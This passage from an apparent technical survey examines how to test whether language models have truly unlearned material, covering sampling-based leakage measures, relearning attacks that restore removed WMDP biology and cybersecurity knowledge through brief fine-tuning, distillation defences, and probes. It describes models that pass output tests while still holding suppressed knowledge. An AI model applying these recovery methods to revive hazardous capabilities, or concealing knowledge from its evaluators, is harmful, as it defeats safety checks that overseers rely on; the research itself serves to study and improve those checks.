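LoUK also shows why a single answer can mislead. It leaked less than half as often as BLUR-NPO on the first try, but more often over 128 tries. Scholten and colleagues' remedy did no better than ordinary NPO in this comparison, perhaps because it reduces the variety of answers without taking into account what the remaining ones mean.

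Average leakage can hide the effect of sampling. In one breakdown, 19% of the questions leaked under greedy decoding. Under sampling, those questions leaked 62.4% of the time, and the other 81% leaked 10.7% of the time. The average rose only from 19% to 20.5%, even though many questions that had looked safe could now leak.

Taking the most revealing answer also magnifies the effect of a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, about 47% of questions with only harmless answers will appear to leak at least once in 64 tries. An evaluator who generated every article 64 times would have the same problem and would need to recheck the flagged claims.

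### MUSE and WMDP

On the news part of MUSE, the score was based on how much of a short reference answer appeared in the model's answer. The NPO model scored 23% with one answer and 94% with 128, close to the original model's 97%. BLUR-NPO's score rose from 12% to 79%.

These scores also include correct guesses. One question is which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The answer is 669, and the reference model also produced it within 64 tries. Without the reference model's full results for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the increase comes from remembered news.

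On WMDP's biology questions, the RMU model chose more correct options as the number of tries increased. Multiple choice is a poor fit for this measure, because random guessing among four options has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight tries. Written answers with no options given were a more useful test, and the RMU model again leaked more with more tries under the most varied sampling.

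The NPO model stayed at 26% on multiple choice and showed no leakage in written answers, but it mostly wrote gibberish. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option, the model chose that option 94% of the time.

The problem persists in newer results. *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, a follow-up by Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), reports leak@64 scores of 73.7% to 96.7% on TOFU after unlearning, compared with 84.3% before. The lowest score came from PARS, the paper's new method. The introduction gives the reduction from PARS as 82.7%, but in the results table the score falls from 84.3% to 73.7%, a reduction of about 13%. On MUSE, scores were 80.6% to 93.2% after unlearning, compared with 96.4% before.

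### RULE: training on the leaks

RULE, the method that the *Leak@k* paper proposes, searches for leaks during training and trains the model against them:

1. Unlearn the forget set with an existing method.
2. Sample many answers to each question from the resulting model. On TOFU, this meant 20 answers per forget question and 5 per retain question.
3. Add the forget-set answers that leak to the forget set, and the correct retain-set answers to the retain set.
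4. Unlearn again with the larger sets, then return to step 2. The experiments used three rounds.

The whole process took about two hours on each benchmark. On TOFU, RULE reduced leakage over 128 tries to 4.1%, equivalent to about 16 of the 400 questions, and slightly improved the score on retained questions. Its closest competitor, PMC, reached 14.9% and damaged retained knowledge much more. PMC, described in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025), trains the model on its own answers, favouring those that differ from the original model's.

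RULE's TOFU result is impressive, but its training used the same 400 questions as the test, and the same kind of judge chose the answers to train against. For MUSE, the team wrote separate training questions and checked that none overlapped with the test. RULE leaked 68% over 128 tries, compared with 79% for the BLUR-NPO model it started from. It scored worse than that model when each question was asked once, and also on retained questions. This suggests that RULE is much better at blocking answers to questions it was trained on than at removing the underlying facts.

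RULE's 4.1% on TOFU is also far below the reference model's 62.2%. A model never trained on facts about Al-Kuwaiti would sometimes guess Kuwait City, whereas the RULE model seems to avoid even lucky guesses. That may be acceptable for hazardous knowledge, but it differs from ignorance and could even help an attacker, because the right answer can stand out by being suspiciously improbable. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues designed PMC partly to avoid this kind of leak.

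Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, give an example where overcorrecting defeats the purpose of unlearning. Someone testing a trading strategy on past data might want a model to forget the 2008 financial crisis. If people at the time put the chance of a recession at 20%, an overcorrected model would put it lower, because its training pushed it away from what happened.

Merchant and Levy therefore compare leak@k with the reference model's score instead of with zero. One version of their method matched the reference model on TOFU, but it had an unusual advantage because it used a small model trained without the forget set to guide the unlearning.

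### What a clean result proves

Suppose none of the n sampled answers leak. The leak@k estimate is then exactly zero, but the true leak rate may not be. If the rate is p, the probability of seeing no leaks in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is also what the yes-or-no bound from Scholten and colleagues gives when there are no leaks.

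Even if 200 answers to one question are all clean, the leak rate could still be about 1.5%. At that rate, someone who asked 64 times would have a 62% chance of getting at least one leak.

For 10,000 clean articles, the bound is 0.03%, which still allows up to 300 leaks in a million similar requests. Lowering the bound to about one leak in a million would take roughly three million clean articles.

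The calculation also assumes that the checker never misses a leak. If it catches only 80% of them, the bound rises to 3/(0.8n), or 375 leaks in a million. An overall rate can hide differences between subjects. A rate of 0.03% could mean that every subject leaks very rarely, or that 3 subjects in 10,000 leak every time.

Articles from a crawl like LLMpedia's would not meet the assumption of independence, because the links in one article determine which subjects come next. Ten thousand such articles could therefore be much weaker evidence than 10,000 independent samples. An evaluator could reduce this problem by drawing subjects at random from a prepared list, but the bound would then apply only to subjects on that list.

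The bound covers only requests like the ones in the sample. Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that their method examines a model's answers to fixed questions, not to every question someone could ask. This is the main limit on the coverage of any behavioural test. Generating more articles from the same prompt lowers the bound for that prompt but doesn't show what the model would write for a different one.

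*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested four unlearning methods on TOFU, three of which had a forget quality of at least 0.919. Varied questions still recovered information in 72.8% to 84.3% of attempts, compared with 87.5% for the unprotected model. Some of these recoveries may be guesses or judging errors, because the paper gives no recovery rate for a reference model and its automatic judge agreed with a human on only seven of ten answers.

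## Relearning tests: retraining on some facts and testing others

Sampling shows what a model writes in its current state, but anyone who has the weights can also train it further. Unlearned models often regain lost knowledge after a little more training, including facts they never stated in earlier tests.

Retraining a model on a handful of facts can bring back other facts that the new text didn't contain. This can happen because methods such as RMU disrupt the model's recall of a whole subject instead of dealing with each fact separately, and retraining can undo that general disruption.

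A higher score after retraining may only mean that the retraining taught the model the answers. Measuring how quickly the score rises helps only if experimenters know how quickly a model with no trace of the knowledge would learn it.

### Facts that cannot teach each other

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, meet this objection by separating the retraining facts from the test facts:

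1. Collect facts so unrelated that knowing all but one gives no help in guessing the last.
2. Divide them at random into a retraining group, T, and a test group, V.
3. Make the model unlearn both groups.
4. Retrain it on T.
5. Test it on V.

If the model then answers the V questions, its weights must still have held the answers, because T could not have supplied them.

Their definition of removal is strict:

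I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ is the original weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and Y is the answer to a question. I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, and the training text had reflected that, complete removal would leave weights that looked no different. A high score on V, the facts held out of retraining, shows that the information is still there, but a low score doesn't prove that it is gone.

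Deeb and Roger used four datasets:

- Years consists of major events of the twentieth century and their dates.
- MMLU is the general exam. They sorted its subjects into ten groups, so the retraining and test questions came from different subjects.
- WMDP-Deduped leaves out WMDP questions that test skills or depend on the same facts as other questions.
- Random Birthdays pairs invented names with random years of birth, which the experimenters first had to train into the model.

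Each test group had 157 questions, and each retraining group had 628. Unlearning used plain statements of the facts, but retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions.

### Most of the knowledge came back

The main experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference, and training on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger measured the result as

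recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

Retraining the original model too is a useful precaution, because practice with the question format could raise any model's score.

For the three datasets of facts from ordinary training, the recovery rate was above 88% with every method. This slightly overstates recovery because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 65%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 57%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores lowers the recovery rate to about 80%, which is still most of the knowledge.

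The need to protect other abilities doesn't explain the failure. When the experimenters applied RMU to the dates so strongly that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, retraining still restored high accuracy on the forgotten dates.

They also checked that the test could detect knowledge they had deliberately hidden. They trained birthdays into the first half of a model's layers, then unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

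### The birthdays that stayed forgotten

The ordinary Random Birthdays experiment had a different result, but only after Deeb and Roger corrected an error in the dataset, which they found because of a conference reviewer's comments. In the first version, some names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining seemed to recover the lost information. On the corrected dataset, the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but it was still high for RMU.

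A rate below 35% suggests that little hidden knowledge remains. The experimenters also retrained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, and its best score on V was 31.2%. Guessing among four options would average 25%, but the best of several attempts on 157 questions will often be a few points higher by luck.

So some unlearned models do pass the test, which makes its other results more convincing. But both successes involved facts the model had learned in a short extra round of training. Deeb and Roger suspect that such training makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse, and they warn that it can make unlearning look more robust than it would be for knowledge from a model's main training. The same concern applies to TOFU and MUSE, which also train a model on their texts shortly before unlearning.

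Retraining on the exact dates of some historical events did recover others, even though the dates have little to do with one another. This is evidence against another possible explanation for the birthday result, that the model stores random birthdays in isolation and so retraining on some can't recover the rest. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) still uses the birthdays as a test, evaluating a new unlearning method on them and on WMDP-Deduped.

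### Harmless text can be enough

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, retrained models on public information that did not answer the test questions. For the WMDP benchmark, they used general paragraphs based on public articles. They then asked the models 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10.

Five unlearning methods had lowered Zephyr-7B's average score from 5.9 to between 1.1 and 2.2. Retraining raised it to between 5.0 and 6.2. These scores reflect the general quality of an answer, so they don't show how many facts the model got right. Three of the retrained models scored above the original, which suggests that retraining did more than restore what unlearning had removed.

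The Harry Potter experiment is more convincing. The researchers made a Llama 2 model memorize an excerpt from one of the novels, then unlearned it. They retrained the model on general facts about the main characters and asked it to complete 15 passages. On a scale where 1 is an exact match with the book, the average score was 0.84 before unlearning, 0.01 to 0.23 afterwards, and 0.44 to 0.78 after retraining. General facts about the characters can't supply the next forty words of a page, so the model must have kept much of the text.

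RMU was harder to reverse. Hu and colleagues could restore the model's multiple-choice scores but not its ability to complete sentences. A model that regains its multiple-choice scores after relearning may therefore still be unable to write an article on the subject.

Doshi and Stickland (2024) went further in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* by retraining models on general web pages, chosen without regard to the forgotten subject. They tested RMU and LLMU. LLMU trains the model to predict the forget text badly while keeping its other predictions close to the original. The table shows percent accuracy on WMDP's biology questions.

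| Model and method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After unlearning, answered questions only | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | 66.3 | 18.5 | 68.9 | 66.2 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 66.3 | 14.6 | 39.1 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3, LLMU | 71.0 | 3.0 | 59.4 | 72.7 |
| Llama 3, RMU | 71.0 | 10.8 | 29.6 | 72.0 |

The scores after unlearning are below chance because the models often failed to choose an option, which counted as a wrong answer. When the LLMU models did choose, they were usually right, so much of their recovery may have come from answering more often. The Llama model with RMU gives the best evidence of hidden knowledge, because it scored close to chance even on the questions it answered, and training on unrelated web pages restored its original score. A few of those pages may have covered biology, but they are very unlikely to have taught the answers to hundreds of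 specialist questions.

### Why unrelated text works

To look for an explanation, Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of common names in which "Anthony" and "Mark" repeatedly appeared together. They then made it unlearn the lists and retrained it on text that stopped at "Anthony". When the pair had appeared seven times in the original lists, the model went on to write "Mark" every time. It did so 23% of the time when the pair had appeared three times, and never when it had appeared once.

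Retraining therefore seems to bring back facts strongly linked to the retraining text. A detail that appeared only once or twice in the training data may stay hidden, so a relearning test could miss the rare details that matter most in a hazardous field.

In the same experiment, retraining on lists of women's names restored the pair 20% of the time, while retraining on gibberish did so only 9% of the time. This suggests that related text works better, but "related" can mean having the same topic or the same form. To separate the two, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, first re-examined an earlier benchmark in which the effect had been attributed to topic. They found that models had been trained more on the on-topic texts. With equal training, those texts lost most of their advantage. In the Harry Potter case, meaningless Latin filler restored about as much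 knowledge as text about the characters did.

They then made a model forget ten of TOFU's invented authors and tried to recover the authors' full names. They retrained it either on other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, or on questions about the full names of different authors. Retraining on different authors' names restored more of the forgotten names with all three unlearning methods, and in one case it quickly recovered names when the other questions recovered none. Nobody could guess an invented author's exact name, so the model must have retained the names.

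These names also came from a short extra round of training, so facts added that way are not always as easy to remove as the random birthdays were. The finding supports Deeb and Roger's choice to retrain and test with questions of the same form. An evaluator who retrained only on ordinary prose about the subject might recover too little and wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

Giving a reference model the same retraining is the best safeguard against the opposite mistake, which is treating all recovery as evidence that unlearning failed. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), which studies models of linked facts rather than language models, reports that even the reference model recovered some of the forgotten facts. Some recovery can therefore be ordinary inference from related facts.

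### The case against resistance

Whether any unlearning method withstands retraining depends heavily on who chooses the retraining. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested ten earlier defences under several settings and measured how much training each model needed to score 60% on WMDP's biology questions. Nine were unlearning methods or methods that try to make a model hard to retrain, with starting scores between 20% and 34%. The tenth was a model trained on filtered data. All ten passed 60% under at least some settings, though the filtered-data model needed the most training.

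The choice of retraining setting could reverse the conclusion about whether unlearning worked. TAR, a method designed to resist retraining, rose only from 29% to 31% under the gentlest setting but passed 60% under every other setting.

These results show how easily an attacker could make a model score well again, but they are weaker evidence that the original knowledge survived. The untouched Llama model's score also rose, from 48% to over 60%, so the retraining must have taught it something, if only how to handle the questions. The speed of retraining is more informative. In one typical setting, the nine models needed between 1.2 and 3.5 times as much training as the untouched model to reach 60%, which is a small obstacle.

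Rosati and colleagues also propose a defence, SpecDef, which barely changes a model's answers but makes ordinary training break the model. They applied it to one of the nine unlearned models, whose score had risen above 60% after retraining. With SpecDef, the score stayed near 20% because the model collapsed during training. SpecDef removed no knowledge, so a relearning test can fail to recover knowledge that the weights still hold. The researchers prove that a skilled attacker can undo a broad class of such defences, with effort that grows in proportion to the size of the model.

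Collapse can also occur by accident. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that some models regained little because unlearning had already ruined their general behaviour.

### Partial gains in 2026

The best results against retraining come from Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, who used the held-out design. They broke down a model's activations into principal components, the separate directions in which the activations vary. A few dominant components account for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed these, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change. Their analysis predicts that

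share of component k recovered ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ_k² n)

where σ_k² is how much the activations vary along component k, n is the amount of retraining and c is a positive constant. Components with little variation recover slowly. Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) therefore ignores the dominant components when it computes the unlearning loss, so that most of the change falls on the minor ones.

The table shows percent accuracy on V after unlearning and again after retraining on T. MLP Breaking disrupts the parts of each layer that probably store facts. CIR, an earlier technique, filters the dominant components out of each training update.

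| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 → 53.9 | 28.0 → 48.7 | 30.8 → 54.9 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 → 52.0 | 29.1 → 57.5 | 29.0 → 49.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

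The original model scored 57.6%, 64.0% and 68.4%. MCU alone made little difference in most cases, and CIR contributed most of the improvement. Together they kept the biology score near chance after retraining, while the MMLU score fell by less than a point. This is much better than the 2024 results, but it depends on tuning. With a different number of excluded components, the biology score after retraining was 36.7%, worse than with CIR alone.

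Rosati and colleagues did not test CIR or MCU, so nobody knows whether the combination would survive their wider range of settings. The main results from Xiao and colleagues rely on a single kind of retraining.

In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) take another approach, which slows harmful training. They added their method, BECON, to NPO and retrained on samples from the WMDP biology forget set. In one comparison, accuracy rose from 26% to 51% with NPO alone and stayed at 26% with BECON. With the largest retraining sample, accuracy reached 63% with NPO alone and 36% with BECON.

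In a separate test of harmful instructions, Nguyen and colleagues varied the training much more widely. The BECON model gave harmful answers 1% of the time after light training but 52.5% of the time after the longest training, close to the 55% to 56% for two older defences. They conclude that BECON "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it".

Other recent gains are smaller or harder to compare. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), a model unlearned with a new method scored 58.4% on WMDP biology after retraining, against 64.5% for one unlearned with ordinary gradient ascent. The original model scored 64.8%, so most of the lost accuracy returned with both methods. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) includes a reference model that received the same retraining, which most of these studies lack. One version of NPO stayed close to the reference model throughout, though the experimenters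 retrained only on a small part of the forget set.

### What retraining adds to a set of articles

When an unlearned model's articles omit a fact, generating more articles can't show whether the fact is gone from the weights or is still there but not appearing in the output. Retraining the model on unrelated facts sometimes can. If the omitted fact then appears in the output, it was still in the weights before retraining.

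The held-out design is hard to apply to a whole technical field, however, because it needs facts that don't help to predict one another, and most facts in such a field do. An article on one technique may explain half of the next, so retraining on some articles could teach the model what it needs to write the others. Deeb and Roger had to discard WMDP questions for this reason, and they say their test doesn't suit abilities such as programming. The test works best on isolated facts, but articles are appealing because they show whether a model can connect facts. It also covers only the questions in V, so it has the same coverage problem as any other fixed list.

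If retraining recovers nothing, that result applies only to the kinds of retraining the experimenters tried. Even a thorough search could miss hidden knowledge if different facts were hidden in different layers, because restoring access to one fact would then not restore access to the others. Deeb and Roger acknowledge this limit.

To run a relearning test, the evaluator needs the model's weights or a service that allows fine-tuning, which rules out many outside checks of commercial models. If retraining restores the model's hazardous knowledge, the evaluator has to protect the retrained model as carefully as the original.

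## A model trained to imitate one that never learned the material

In most relearning studies, the unlearned models still behaved differently from a reference model, for example by leaking answers or writing gibberish. Even a model that closely matches a reference model's outputs may retain the knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, built such a model and found that it could still regain the missing ability quickly.

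### The imitation experiment

Lee and colleagues trained small models from scratch, so they controlled what each one learned. They worked in two settings:

| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to keep | English | Addition and subtraction |
| Ability to remove | Korean | Multiplication and division |
| Model size | 100 million parameters | 300 million parameters |
| Measure | How well the model predicts new text | Share of problems solved |

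In each setting, they trained an original model with both abilities and a reference model with only the ability to be kept. (They call the original the "reference model" and the second model the "oracle".) In the language setting, the original model trained on about a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and the reference model trained only on the English.

They then trained the original model to copy the reference model's outputs. This technique is called distillation, and the model that copies is the student of the other, the teacher. Training shrinks the difference between the two models' probabilities for the next token, which the experimenters measured by KL divergence:

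KL = Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

Here p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. The result is zero only if the two models give every token the same probability.

The training text included Korean, so the student learned to predict Korean as badly as the reference model did. In the language setting, the student trained on all of the pretraining text once. The divergence approached zero in both settings, and Lee and colleagues describe the match as effectively perfect.

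They also trained a fresh student, which copied the same teacher but started from random weights. The first student, called the converted student here, started as the original model. After training, both students had nearly the same outputs as the reference model.

Finally, the experimenters retrained both students and the reference model on the missing ability for 500 steps. For Korean, this used about 8 million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean text in the original model's training. They tried ten learning rates, which control how far each step changes the weights, and focused on the rate that restored the most ability.

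The converted student relearned quickly in both settings. The fresh student and the reference model relearned much more slowly, at similar speeds. The converted student was faster at every learning rate.

The two students had the same teacher and training objective, so the converted student's advantage must come from its starting weights, which kept some of what the original model had learned about Korean despite the extra training. The retraining text cannot explain the advantage, because the reference model learned much less from the same text.

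### Why outputs cannot settle the question

If both students produce the same outputs, a behavioural test must give them the same result, even though one still has much of the ability and the other never had it. The test is therefore wrong about one of them, whether the result is "removed" or "not removed".

A larger test doesn't help if the two students' outputs match on all its prompts. A million articles from the converted student would look like a million articles from the fresh one. Articles also reveal less than the token probabilities Lee and colleagues matched, because an article shows only which tokens the model picked.

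This is a problem for any definition of successful unlearning that refers only to predictions. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) gives one such definition:

(1/m) × Σ ‖Pred(θᵤ, xᵢ) − Pred(θᵣ, xᵢ)‖² ≤ ε

Here θᵤ is the unlearned model, θᵣ is a model retrained without the forget set, x₁ to xₘ are the test inputs, and ε is the largest difference the evaluator will accept. The converted student could meet this standard on ordinary English and Korean text and still relearn Korean quickly.

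*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) proves a related result for classifiers, that an unlearned model can give exactly the same outputs as a retrained one on a whole dataset while its internal representations differ. The theorem alone doesn't establish hidden knowledge. For example, doubling the numbers that one layer passes on and halving the weights applied to them would change the representations but not what the model knows.

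Yong and colleagues also experimented with image classifiers. One unlearning method reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0%, the same as retraining did. But the model's representations of that class scored only 0.52 for similarity to those of retrained models, while a separately retrained model scored 0.80. They also report that such leftover differences made relearning faster.

There is a weaker parallel in language models. *Where, What, and How to Forget* compared unlearning methods after bringing each model's WMDP accuracy to about 40%. Retraining then restored the lost accuracy faster in some models than in others. But models with similar scores can still produce different outputs, so a more detailed behavioural test might have told these models apart.

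### A fresh student of an unlearned teacher

A developer who had a reference model could simply release it. Lee and colleagues therefore asked whether an ordinary unlearned model could serve as the teacher instead. Their procedure, Unlearn-and-Distill, has two steps:

1. Unlearn the original model with gradient difference, RMU or maximizing entropy (MaxEnt), which pushes the model to give every token the same probability on forget text.
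2. Train a student with random starting weights to copy the unlearned model on the original training text.

Only the first step needs labelled examples of what to forget and what to keep. In the language setting, these examples made up less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering the data would have meant labelling all of it.

The teachers seemed to have forgotten thoroughly. After MaxEnt, the model's prediction error on Korean rose from 3.5 to 12.4, close to the score of about 12.5 it would get by treating all of the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary as equally likely. Its error on English barely changed. In arithmetic, accuracy fell from 87% to 1% on multiplication and division, and from 88% to 80% on addition and subtraction.

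Retraining still restored the teachers' lost abilities quickly. The students relearned more slowly than their teachers with all three methods in both settings, and some were nearly as slow as the model trained on filtered data.

The weakest result came from RMU in arithmetic, where the student resisted relearning more than its teacher but much less than the filtered-data model. This teacher still solved 6.8% of multiplication and division problems, and only 62% of addition and subtraction problems. Lee and colleagues suggest that a student's resistance depends on how well its teacher balances forgetting and retention.

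### Why the student lacks what the teacher holds

The student learns only from the teacher's predicted probabilities. The teacher's weights still contain structure that supports Korean, but that structure no longer improves the teacher's predictions. Training the student to match those predictions therefore doesn't reward it for forming the same structure.

In a later essay, *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, the paper's first author, Bruce W. Lee, argues that most unlearning changes only how the model responds and leaves this structure in place. Further training can then reconnect the structure, which is easier than learning the ability from scratch. The essay compares this with research on "subliminal learning", in which a student model picks up a teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated data, but only if both models started from the same weights.

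This explanation fits the results, though the experiments measured how fast the models relearned and did not identify the structure itself.

In *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), a GPT-2 teacher learned random pairings between token sequences and labels. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for some of the sequences could then label some of the others correctly. Because the pairings were random, the student couldn't have worked them out from a general pattern. The teacher had not undergone unlearning, but a teacher whose unlearning hid its knowledge poorly might pass some of it on in a similar way.

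### Damaging the weights before distilling

Training a fresh student costs about as much as training the original model. Lee and colleagues propose a compromise called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

1. Unlearn the original model.
2. Copy it, shrink the copy's weights and mix in random noise.
3. Train the damaged copy to imitate the undamaged one until it regains at least 95% of the performance on what it should keep, or has gone through all the pretraining text once.

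The second step follows the formula

θ_damaged = (1 − α) × θ_unlearned + α × β × N

where N is a set of random weights, α controls the amount of damage and β the size of the noise. With α at 0, the copy is unchanged. With α and β both at 1, it is a completely fresh model.

More damage made the student more resistant to relearning, but repairing it also took more compute. At an α of 0.6, the repair used about 35% of the pretraining text in the language setting and 20% in arithmetic. At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance of the filtered-data model using 60–80% as much compute. Lee and colleagues measured compute in training steps, and distillation also requires running the teacher, so the real saving may be smaller.

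UNDO was then tested on WMDP with Gemma-2-2B, which Google had trained on 2 trillion tokens. The compute budget limited the repair to 300 million tokens, 0.015% of that amount. The table shows how well the model recovered its general knowledge.

| Damage (α) | MMLU accuracy after repair |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

The damage level that had worked well in the small models reduced this one to chance performance, so the researchers settled for a level of 0.25. This slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity, but other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. Lee and colleagues expect developers with more computing power to do better, which is plausible. However, the WMDP test had no version of Gemma trained on filtered data for comparison, so it can't show how close UNDO came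 to removing the material.

Damaging all the weights may also be wasteful. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of predicting how much knowledge retraining would restore. Across 30 unlearned models, the total distance the weights had moved had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the amount restored. A measure of whether the changes fell on weights used more for forget text than for retain text was a much better predictor, with a correlation of −0.78.

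Their own method sets such weights to zero. On a 14-billion-parameter model, it lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score from 58% to 43%, and the score was still 42% after retraining on retain text. With RMU, the same retraining raised the score from 48% to 55%. But 42% is far above chance, and the method also cut the MMLU score from 79% to 67%.

Bruce Lee's essay is more pessimistic. He argues that robust unlearning requires substantial damage, though damage alone isn't sufficient, and that it may be impossible without a lot of compute. The experiments don't establish so broad a claim, and the partial gains in resistance to retraining reported by Xiao and colleagues are a reason to leave the question open.

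### How far the argument reaches

The imitation experiment used models far smaller than the ones companies release, and larger models may store or lose knowledge differently. The abilities were also simple. The multiplication problems, for instance, used only whole numbers from 1 to 20.

Korean and multiplication are general skills, whereas a developer may want to remove particular hazardous facts. The converted student may have kept general knowledge of Korean, such as its grammar, but few of the facts it had read in Korean. The experimenters retrained the models on Korean text and tested how well they predicted other Korean text, so they did not measure whether specific facts returned. Deeb and Roger's method of retraining on some facts and testing unrelated ones would test that better.

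Because of these limits, it is still unknown how often hidden abilities survive in large models whose outputs look clean. The general rule that matching outputs imply removal is still false, because a single counterexample is enough to refute it.

### What a supporter of mass generation could reply

How strong that counterexample is depends on how widely the outputs match. Lee and colleagues matched outputs on a given body of text, and an average divergence near zero could hide large differences on a few unusual prompts. The converted student might have shown some knowledge of Korean if asked to translate a sentence or continue a text that mixed the two languages. Generating thousands of varied articles might expose such differences, but this is an inference, since Lee and colleagues did not try it.

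Yang and Yeung (2026) offer some support in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*. They taught small models invented facts, applied several unlearning methods and compared the results with reference models that had never learned the facts. Some unlearned models closely matched the reference on the wordings used in training. On new wordings, however, these models assigned the facts much higher probability than a model that had never learned them would. The difference averaged 2.82 nats, or a factor of about 17 in probability. Testing with more wordings revealed knowledge that the original comparison had missed.

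But the same study found a limit to this approach. Yang and Yeung built models that still held the facts but lowered the probability of the forgotten answers. In 12 of 45 cases, these models passed every output test. Yang and Yeung argue that no finite set of queries can rule out this kind of suppression.

A supporter of the test could also point out that the converted student had unusually good conditions for hiding an ability, with a perfect example to copy and long training. Ordinary unlearning has neither, and many unlearned models leak knowledge or write nonsense, either of which would show up in their articles. Mass generation could therefore still catch many failures.

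Suppression may be enough for a model that people can use only through a company's interface and can't fine-tune. Bruce Lee's essay accepts this for some threats. This argument doesn't work for a model with public weights.

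## Looking for removed knowledge inside the model

If the articles don't make clear whether a model still holds some knowledge, an evaluator who has the weights can measure the model's internal activity as it processes a question. That activity may contain traces of knowledge that never appears in the output.

### What a probe measures

A probe is usually a small classifier trained on a model's activations. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can tell true statements about capital cities from false ones. The evaluator gives it sentences such as "Lima is the capital of Peru" and "Lima is the capital of Chile", records the activations at the last word, and trains the probe to separate the true sentences from the false ones. A linear probe computes

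score = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations, and w and b are numbers that training adjusts. A positive score means "true".

Belinkov (2021) reviews the method in *Probing Classifiers* and warns that it has serious limitations despite its apparent success. One objection is that the probe may have learned the answers itself. If its training data included the pair Lima and Peru, it could store that pair in w and score well on it, whether or not the model contains it. The simplest precaution is to test the probe on facts absent from its training data.

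Another is a control task, which Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They worked on grammar, and their control gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing in the model could explain those labels, so a probe that predicted them must have memorized them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI models, gives the resulting measure:

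selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 90% on the real task and 85% on the control has a selectivity of only five points, so the 90% is weak evidence about the model.

The other standing objection is that a probe may find information the model cannot use. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that this can happen. If a model's last layer doesn't respond to changes along some direction in the activations, that direction can carry the answer without affecting the output. To check whether the model uses the information, experimenters have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

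Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, build such a check into a score. They need the original model, the unlearned one and a reference model:

1. Run the original model on a sentence that contains the fact, but replace its activations at one layer with the reference model's. Measure how far the log-probability of the right answer falls.
2. Do the same with the unlearned model's activations.
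3. Divide the second fall by the first, and limit the result to between 0 and 1.

If the reference model's activations lower the log-probability by 2 and the unlearned model's lower it by 0.5, the score for that layer is 0.25, which means most of the knowledge is still there in a form the original model can use. The full score is the average over the layers where the reference model's activations lower the log-probability enough to matter.

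On TOFU's invented authors, a 1-billion-parameter model trained without half of the forget set scored 0.496, close to the expected value. Lee, Kim and Jo also tested how well 20 measures could separate 30 models trained on the forget set from 30 trained without it. Their score reached 0.971, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The truth ratio, which uses only output probabilities, reached 0.947, so looking inside the model helped only slightly in this test. Their score held up much better than the truth ratio when they retrained the models.

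### Reading an answer the model conceals

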